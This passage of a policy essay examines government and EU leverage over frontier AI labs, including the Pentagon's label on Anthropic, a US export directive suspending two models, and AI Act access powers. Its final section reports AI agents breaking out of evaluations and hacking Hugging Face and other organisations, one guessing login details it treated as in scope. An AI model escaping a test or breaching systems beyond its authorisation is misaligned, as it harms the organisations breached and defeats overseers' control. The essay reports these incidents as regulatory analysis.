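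Her reading seems closer to the purpose of a law about sabotage. The majority's reading could cover ordinary products. The National Law Review warns that the government could apply the label to a software company merely because the company can cut off customers who don't pay.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse predicted that the judges would probably take the case, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s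 Case Next?*, 2026). The same day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk (interview reprinted in Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The label under the 2018 law was still in force in late November.

The punishment did less damage than Anthropic had feared. The company told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. But the judges noted that its reported valuation had passed $900 billion since the exclusion, and according to Prospect, the refusal probably won it some customers. On 19 November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing to date, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. In the bargaining example, this means the government's threat added less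 to B than expected.

The government also found it hard to do without Anthropic. According to CNBC's reporting in Freedom Bunker, the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. It also wanted the company to keep supplying the model for up to six months, even while it forbade contractors to use it. In April, The Next Web reported that the White House was drafting an order that would let federal agencies get around the government's labeling of Anthropic as a security risk and use Mythos. This suggests that the government had few alternatives to Anthropic's models.

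However, the Pentagon found alternatives, and by September it was ready to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic could keep its own model out of autonomous weapons, but the military could still use another company's. A lab would have Fried's "veto over state action" only if every other capable lab refused the same use, or if it were far ahead of the rest.

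The dispute is harder to explain because OpenAI's published limits overlap with the two that Anthropic would not give up. The department may have more say over how OpenAI's limits are interpreted. Michael also complained that Anthropic's terms barred battlefield management and weapons development, which goes well beyond the two uses Anthropic names. Or officials may have wanted to punish a critic, which is the explanation Judge Lin accepted. It is unclear from the public record which of these mattered most.

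### Whether domestic law settles the matter

The main objection is that labs are subject to the law of a state. According to an analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the leading labs have immense influence, but the countries where they operate can legislate against them, while nothing comparable limits what states may do to one another. Bremmer similarly conceded in 2021 that the servers, money and people of technology companies are all on some state's territory. The Pentagon's label showed how severely a government can treat a company at home, and the export control directive in June showed that a government can also reach the company's customers abroad.

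AI labs accept a good deal of supervision even without a law requiring it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors to monitor the safety of their models by the end of December. Each company will also aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by the end of January 2027. The labs would have little reason to sign such an accord if they could ignore the US government.

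Most governments, though, don't make the laws that govern the AI labs. The US government's power to regulate a lab doesn't help an Australian minister who wants a model the lab has withheld, and may even hurt if Congress or the White House decides to keep the model in the United States. The Lowy Institute advises Australia to use its minerals and energy to win influence over the AI industry.

A government that depends on a domestic lab must weigh the harm to itself before using its powers against that lab. The Pentagon could issue its label within days of Anthropic's refusal, but it needed until the autumn to replace the models. A complete cut-off would have hurt its own operations during those months. The Cairo Review predicts that such dependence will make states more demanding, because a military that relies on a frontier model will want guaranteed access and the right to override its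 maker. Dependence may therefore protect a lab from sudden punishment while giving officials a stronger reason to bring it under their control.

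## The view that the labs' home government decides

On the evening of 12 June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer in the world. People who think a lab's home government decides who gets frontier AI rely mainly on that letter, the export control directive. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that one issue now appeared settled: the government, not the companies, would determine whether a model was too dangerous. The Commerce Department took only a few hours to stop Anthropic's foreign sales, while the Pentagon was still fighting the company in court over how the military could use its models.

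### Eighteen days in June

The directive contradicted a ten-day-old policy. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and security that let labs volunteer to have the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. Officials had reportedly cut that period from 90 days after lobbying, according to *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House. Three agencies, including the Treasury and the NSA, had 60 days to devise a classified test of hacking ability and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model" (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). The order creates no "mandatory governmental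 licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. American officials had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards alongside UK AISI and private testers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required it, without explanation, to get an individual licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

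Within hours, Anthropic had cut off everybody because it could not tell foreign users from Americans, though its older models stayed available. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that business and government users in allied countries usually had no remedy under their contracts. Most companies' contingency plans cover a supplier that fails, but not one whose government forbids it to deliver.

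Commerce had not ordered a worldwide shutdown, and Americans could lawfully have kept using Fable. Andrew Reddie, a policy researcher at Berkeley, writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that switching the models off for everyone may also have served a political purpose. Whatever Anthropic intended, the shutdown gave American customers the same complaint as foreign ones. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick. In the letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether other commercially available models had the same capability, what would persuade the department to lift the requirement, and who in the administration would decide.

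Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. The first came on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex to his letter, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Chatham House observed that all the approved organisations were American. For a few days, an American utility on the list could use Mythos 5, the unfiltered model, while ordinary customers could not use Fable 5, the filtered one.

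On 30 June Commerce ended the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter against the bypass that had alarmed officials. It had also promised to give designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside computing power for government testing, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

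Fable went back on sale worldwide the next day. The order no longer blocked foreign organisations from getting Mythos 5, but they still couldn't get it, and ENISA waited until September. So Washington's wishes seem to have limited foreign access to Mythos for much longer than its order did, unless Anthropic had other reasons it has not made public.

### Why the government acted

Both sides agree that the affair began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to get answers out of Fable 5 that its safeguards were supposed to block. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, contacted the administration.

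By the government's account, the finding was serious and Anthropic mishandled it. David Sacks said that officials had asked the company to fix Fable or withdraw it, that Amodei had refused, and that export controls were a reluctant last resort. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Alan Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

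Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. After two weeks of work with Amazon and the government, it reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable to write code exploiting one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. These were the company's own tests, and it had a large financial stake in the result. However, it says the Commerce Department's testers examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

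Albergotti (2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*) gave a third account on 13 June, reporting that officials had acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. He had one anonymous source and could not establish which group it was or how it got in. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. Froman mentions another theory, that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecoms company a powerful version of the model without the White House's permission.

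Unlike the jailbreak, the China story would explain why the order covered Mythos 5. That model was never meant to have Fable's cybersecurity filters, so a way around them revealed nothing new about it. Lutnick's reliance on a rule about foreign military intelligence also fits the China story. On the other hand, Commerce released Fable once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak, which suggests that officials did care about it. Others saw the order as further punishment for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. Sacks denied any connection, but Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order as proof that the military had been right to drop the company. Commerce has published no findings, so outsiders can't settle which account is right.

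Anthropic's warnings had also made the order easier to justify. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that if you "describe your product as a munition in every press release", a government will eventually believe you.

Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist who works on AI policy, thinks the dispute depended on a choice between two standards for restricting a model, and that officials had never openly made that choice (*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?*, 2026). Officials can consider how much a model adds to what an adversary could already do with other models, or they can restrict any model that has a sensitive capability, whatever else is on the market. Anthropic's defence relies on the first standard. Hoefer thinks critics of the second dismiss it too quickly, because nobody can take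 a capability back once it has spread. Anthropic had made much the same argument for withholding Mythos in April. But nearly every frontier model has some sensitive capability, so officials who applied the second standard consistently would have to restrict nearly all of them. They did not put GPT-5.5 under export controls, even though Anthropic said it could do the same things.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

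American controls on civilian technology with military uses are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technical information as well as physical goods. BIS can add an item to its control list by issuing a public rule. It can also act much faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which requires the company to get a licence for certain transactions, effective immediately and without public comment. According to Rozenshtein, BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

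Lutnick cited two legal powers. The 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, though the four House members asked whether his department had carried out the consultation and public notice the law requires. The regulations also let BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the model's reported hacking abilities gave some basis for that concern, but finds no precedent for using the power against every foreign person in every country.

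The order reached people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. If an engineer in Texas shows a controlled chip design to a Canadian colleague on a work visa, she has exported it to Canada. The rule fits Anthropic's foreign engineers reasonably well, since some of them work directly with the weights. It fits customers much less well. They send questions and get answers but never see the weights, the source code or the model's design, so it is hard to say what technology Anthropic has released to them.

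BIS had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that this kind of service was not an export, as long as the foreigners using the software remotely received no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring remote use under export control, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that in 2016 BIS wrote that merely potential access to technology is not a release of it.

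The Harvard essay expects Commerce to answer that access gradually transfers the technology through distillation. It finds a counterexample in the regulations. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. A determined engineer can work back from object code to something like the source, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States does not count as a deemed export. If that risk doesn't make object code controlled technology, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make a chatbot's answers controlled technology.

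Much depends on what Commerce thought it was controlling. Rozenshtein discusses three possibilities.

| What Commerce might control | Whom the control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Mainly Anthropic's foreign engineers | Customers of a hosted model never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as help with hacking tools | Foreigners who obtain such answers | Lutnick's letter covered whole models, not particular answers |
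| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS had long said that remote use is not an export |

Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive overturned. Commerce withdrew the directive a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on whether using a hosted model is an export.

BIS has since moved closer to controlling remote use, but only for computing power. In November it issued a rule that restricts the use of advanced chips in data centres, including those abroad, by companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this departs from the bureau's earlier advice on cloud computing. BIS described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which the firm takes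 as a sign of disagreement within the government. The rule also deleted a Biden-era control on the weights of the most powerful closed models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Trump administration had never enforced that control. Because the November rule covers chips and servers, a new order against a hosted model would face the same legal doubts as the June directive.

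### GPT-5.6 and approval by request

Those doubts matter less if labs comply without an order. On 25 June, while Fable was still switched off, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time Washington had asked an American lab to restrict a launch in advance.

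OpenAI agreed. The next day it opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to a report by The Information summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. In its public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said only that it had shared its partners' participation with the government. It added that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others.

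OpenAI had also rated the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, below its own critical threshold for hacking. In tests on two web browsers, the model found flaws and pieces of an attack but did not build a complete one by itself. Even so, the White House was limiting the model's sale under an executive order that made review voluntary, and OpenAI had no legal duty to agree. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor that reportedly refused a request, and it said a limited preview was the best route to a broad release within weeks.

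Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* calls American practice a "de-facto licensing regime" run through export controls. That is accurate for Anthropic in June, but OpenAI never received an export control directive, and the White House still got a say over its customers. The request in September that both labs hold back new models from UK AISI worked the same way. An informal request may be harder for a foreign government to deal with than a formal order, because there is no published decision to challenge and often no announcement that a restriction exists.

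### Farrell and Newman's chokepoints

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman offered a theory of this kind of power in "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019). Global networks for payments and data tend to run through a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can use it against others. It can cut an adversary off from the network (the "chokepoint effect") or monitor what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect"). One of their examples was SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. American officials searched its records for terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 pressure from the United States and Europe led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

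Hirschman's theory of trade was about pairs of countries, but the US government needs only authority over a company that Finns depend on to have power over Finnish access to AI, even if the two countries don't trade in it. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, argue that frontier AI fits Farrell and Newman's template, although its hub is a handful of products and the cloud services that deliver them. They describe the June directive as closing a chokepoint. Froman compares American control of the models to China's control of magnets and Iran's position on the Strait of Hormuz.

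The panopticon effect has received less attention. Anthropic already stores the traffic on its strongest models, and in June it promised the US government that it would report significant patterns of misuse and share its threat intelligence reports before publishing them. These reports cover attackers, not customers' everyday work, but a foreign agency that uses Mythos to search its own networks has to trust both Anthropic and Washington to respect that distinction.

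The June events show that Washington can deny access, but not that it can use the threat of denial to win concessions from other countries, which is the part of the theory that matters most for diplomacy. Lutnick asked nothing of Europe. The pressure fell on Anthropic, and foreign users lost access to the models as a side effect. Hirschman would reply that a threat can work without being stated. That may be why, at the G7 summit five days later, Ursula von der Leyen praised American handling of powerful models, though she may simply have been polite.

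Washington's power is also mostly a veto. It can stop Anthropic from serving a foreign bank, but there is no known case of it forcing the company to serve one. A foreign government that wants a withheld model therefore needs the lab to agree and the White House not to object. The big British banks kept waiting for Mythos even though Anthropic was willing to share it with them, according to the governor of the Bank of England.

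### "Trusted partners" after Evian

Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported on 16 June that leaders at the G7 summit in Evian had discussed exceptions to the ban, which would let a limited number of "trusted partners" use American frontier models. The partners could be countries or companies, and they would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026).

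President Macron argued that wider access would also serve the United States, because nobody would buy American AI that could be switched off at any moment. He expected progress within weeks. Altman told the leaders that AI companies should not make the rules: "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine". Nine days later his company let the White House help choose its customers, which was consistent with that position.

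Soon afterwards, in his letter of 26 June, Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners", but unlike the Europeans he meant the American organisations that could regain access to Mythos 5. Chatham House wrote in July that the Trump administration preferred bilateral partnerships to multilateral decisions, and that a scheme limited to certain countries would make other countries more afraid of falling behind.

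There is no public sign that the G7 scheme had taken formal shape by early December. Allies instead got access case by case, as ENISA did in September and Britain's testers did in October. This suits the home government, because without a list based on published criteria, a refused ally has no basis for questioning its exclusion and can only ask again. It may also suit allies with good connections in Washington, which gives them little reason to push hard for common rules.

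### How long the chokepoint can stay closed

Washington reversed its restriction after 18 days, which is the simplest objection to the view that it decides. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while comparable models remained available elsewhere. Rozenshtein noted at the time that the administration also wanted a quick end to the dispute, because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

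The objection works for Fable, which has millions of users, many of them American, but much less well for Mythos. The government readmitted a small group of American users to Mythos within two weeks, and after that the people still waiting were mostly foreigners with no vote and little influence in Congress. The limits on foreign access lasted for months and did the government little political harm. Washington's control is therefore strongest over withheld models, because so few people can use them. To get Fable back, Anthropic also had to accept a stricter filter, which blocks more harmless programming requests, and a closer relationship with government testers.

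Critics also complain that the controls hurt American companies most. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (2026), Alvin Wang Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser report that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading labs were born abroad. A ban on foreign nationals bars many of them from the models they built. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the ban would drive Chinese-born researchers home. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, pointed out that the same administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China while keeping Britain from using American models.

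This damage was short-lived. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos after two weeks, and the company's record stock market listing in November suggests that investors were not put off for long. A permanent ban on foreign staff would do more lasting damage, and officials presumably knew it. That prospect limits how often Washington can impose such bans, but it does little to restrain quieter requests like the one to OpenAI.

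Graylin and Rosenwasser's larger worry is that restrictions send customers to Chinese models. The day after the directive, the Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised it as free of borders. Japan's Sakana promoted a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". On OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026.

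These figures show a strong trend but are weak evidence of the directive's effect, because Graylin and Rosenwasser published them on 1 July, when the directive was less than three weeks old. Nearly all the growth must have come before it. Z.ai also could not have trained a model overnight, so the directive gave it only a sales pitch. *Fable of the Mythos Saga*, from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, makes the related argument that ad hoc American controls could help China. Drawing on that paper, Woodward and Rogoyski add that China also controls exports and could restrict its own labs' future models, for instance if someone used one to attack Chinese interests. A government that moves from Claude to Qwen therefore replaces its dependence on Washington with some dependence on Beijing, although it can keep running the weights it has already downloaded.

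Chinese models were also weaker at cybersecurity, the skill governments most wanted from Mythos. In July, British and American government testers had Moonshot's new Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network. It completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 or 7 for the best closed models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A national cybersecurity agency therefore can't yet switch to a Chinese model without much loss, though an office that uses AI to draft letters can.

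Critics also cite the failure of American controls on encryption in the 1990s. The US government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export to keep adversaries from using it to hide their communications. Researchers published the methods anyway, programmers shared the software, and industry lobbied against the rules. By 2000 the government had dismantled most of them. People usually conclude that export controls can't contain something that anyone can copy almost for free.

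That lesson applies directly to open-weight models and partly to distillation. It doesn't apply to Mythos, whose weights stay on servers that Anthropic and its cloud suppliers control. In 1995 a person could carry an encryption program out of the country on a floppy disk, but a Mythos user in Lisbon receives only the model's answers, which Anthropic can stop providing the same day.

Woodward and Rogoyski offer a closer parallel in satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, which was enough to make others build their own systems, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Russia revived GLONASS, China built BeiDou, and Europe, despite decades of alliance with Washington, built Galileo. If frontier models follow this precedent, Washington's control over them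 will gradually weaken as other states build or buy alternatives, but not soon. European governments agreed to build Galileo in 2002, and it began offering services in December 2016. Until then, European users relied mostly on the Americans to keep the signal on.

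## The view that EU law can compel access

The European Commission says the AI Act lets it demand access to AI models made in America. Virkkunen, the Commission's head of tech sovereignty, said in June that from August "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory", according to Agence Europe. She was answering a question about the AI Office's staff. At the time, ENISA was still waiting for access to Mythos.

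On this view, the EU had little power in the spring only because its law was not yet fully in force. The Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could neither investigate the makers nor fine them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists during that year. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* concluded that EU regulators depended on labs to volunteer access. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

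### What the Commission can demand

Article 91 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, lets the Commission ask a lab for documents the lab is already required to keep, and for any other information needed to judge whether the lab is complying. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

Article 92 allows the AI Office, after consulting the AI Board of member states, to evaluate a model itself if the lab's documents are not enough to show whether the lab is complying. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic risks at Union level", meaning dangers such as large-scale cyberattacks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such risks. A lab must notify the Commission within two weeks of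 reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For the evaluation, the Commission can request access through the kind of interface customers use or by other technical means, "including source code".

The Commission set out what this could involve in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted on 20 July. Access can include the model's weights, the servers that host it and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The lab must not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation, so it could hardly give a filtered model to testers measuring the model's hacking skill. The Commission can also require the lab to switch off any logging of what the testers do. If the Commission used its legal power, it could therefore decide how much Anthropic sees of the testing and which configuration the testers get, two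 points that remain unclear in ENISA's arrangement.

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a lab comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a lab that ignores such a request. It can also end a case by making a lab's promises legally binding.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. This power appears in the Commission's own regulation but not in Articles 91 to 93, so a lab might argue in court that the Commission had given itself more power than the legislators gave it.

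### How large a fine could be

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a lab that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, answers a request for information falsely or not at all, fails to take a measure the Commission has requested, or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum is 3 per cent of the lab's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher for labs with a turnover below €500 million, so a small lab could owe much more than 3 per cent of its turnover.

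| Worldwide turnover | 3 per cent of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15 per cent |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3 per cent |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 3 per cent |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion | 3 per cent |

Basing the maximum fine on the previous year's turnover favours fast-growing companies. If a lab's turnover rises from €10 billion to €40 billion in a year, its maximum fine that year is €300 million, or 0.75 per cent of its current turnover. The 7 per cent maximum that The Indian Express mentioned in July applies to other breaches of the Act.

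The Commission might impose less than the maximum fine. It has to consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which regulators use to put pressure on a company that keeps refusing, but it sets no amount for them, so it is unclear whether the amount a lab owed would keep growing while it withheld access.

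### Models offered only to chosen firms

The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply once a lab has "placed" a model on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, and neither definition sets a minimum number of customers (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). A lab could argue that Mythos isn't on any market because nobody can simply buy it, but these definitions make that argument weak.

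The Commission's examples, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, include supply through a programming interface, through a cloud service, or as a copy on a customer's servers. A single German company using Mythos through Amazon's cloud would probably be enough. The Commission's legal case was much weaker in April, when Mythos Preview had no known users in the EU. It improved in June, when Anthropic reportedly extended access to organisations in seven EU countries.

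The case for compelling access to Mythos 5 is better still because it is the same underlying model as Fable 5, which Anthropic has sold in Europe since June except during the suspension. The Commission could argue that its right to evaluate the model on sale includes testing it without the filters. Anthropic could reply that Fable and Mythos are separate products with separate customers. The Commission's reading looks stronger because the Act regulates models and the filters are separate systems placed around the model, but no court has ruled on it.

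The Commission would have found it harder to compel access to Mythos 5.1 in September, because Anthropic was supplying it only to American organisations. Unless Anthropic also sold the same underlying model in Europe, the Commission had little basis for demanding access.

### Models that stay inside the lab

A lab can also keep a model only for its own staff. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, says it is an open question whether the Act covers this.

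The argument against coverage is based on the Act's wording. For AI systems, meaning finished applications, the Act applies when a company sells them or "puts them into service", which includes its own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market. The Act's definition of these models also excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

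Pistillo's best argument for coverage is that a lab can't do much with a bare model. To have it write code or run experiments, staff have to connect it to tools and data, which turns it into a system. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its maker builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The recital makes an exception for purely internal uses that affect nobody outside the company, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says this exception doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Pistillo adds that if internal models were excluded, the Act would oddly cover a company's less capable internal systems but miss its most powerful ones.

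This view fits the purpose of the Act, but it has two weaknesses. First, a recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it. Second, there must be some link to the EU, such as staff in a European office who use the model or its output. The Commission has an argument if a lab's engineers in Dublin use an unreleased model, but a very weak one if only engineers in San Francisco use it. Only the Court of Justice can settle these points, because the Commission's guidelines on them are not binding.

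### How far the research exemption goes

Article 2(6), one of two further provisions that exempt research, covers models that a lab develops and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this narrowly, because a general-purpose model that also helps to build the company's products has more than one purpose.

The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law. That law treats work as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and treats scaling up production as product development. The AI equivalent of laboratory work might be deliberately giving a model a flaw to study it. Pistillo admits that the comparison has limits, because size doesn't always separate science from industry. The particle collider at CERN, for example, is enormous but makes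 no product.

Article 2(8) contains a broader exemption, for research, testing and development on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service. This exemption matters more when something goes wrong during a test. Pistillo argues that it ends once a lab starts using the model internally, and that it is unclear which earlier activities it covers. It does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes a model that breaks out of its test environment by accident.

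### What the code of practice adds

Labs that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models accept duties that apply during development. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Pistillo quotes the signatories' promise to assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle" and to continue developing or using a model only if they judge the risks acceptable.

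Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators examine models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A lab can skip the outside evaluation if it shows that the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if it looks for a suitable evaluator and fails to find one. The lab chooses the evaluators, so the promise does not entitle ENISA or the AI Office to be among them.

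The code helps the Commission indirectly. The AI Office can ask a lab how it has kept its commitments under the code, and Article 101 requires the Commission to take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. But a lab may also show by other means that it complies with the Act.

### Evaluation access without defensive access

Even a successful demand under Article 92 would not help a bank that wants to check its own software. The article gives the AI Office the power to demand access for two purposes, and the implementing regulation requires the access to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. The Commission may appoint outside experts, but they work on its behalf and must keep what they learn confidential.

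An evaluation could also bring the Commission some defensive benefit. To measure the risk to Europe, testers might run a model against software that European power companies use, and they could report any flaws to the software's makers. But they could not justify a permanent repair service, and their access would end when the evaluation did. The Commission's July action plan, which includes a "blueprint" for access and trusted users, deals with defensive access separately and depends on the labs' cooperation.

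### The agents that escaped

The first real test of the powers came from accidents during model evaluations, not from a refusal of access. In July OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. On 18 September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The model had found information online and guessed login details, treating these as within the scope of the test.

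The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In some, the office asked developers about the security of their models, outside evaluation and the monitoring of use, and in others it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. On 9 October Virkkunen met the scientific panel to discuss the escapes.

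Five days later, in a speech in Dublin, Virkkunen said that the office had sent requests on security, external evaluation and monitoring, but she named no companies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified the recipients as OpenAI and Anthropic. She may have been describing the August requests, which covered closely matching subjects. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission wrote to both companies in October about the escapes themselves, and asked whether the escapes had affected any organisations in the EU.

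On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both labs that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. If that was all it had done, it had not yet used its power to demand access to either lab's models.

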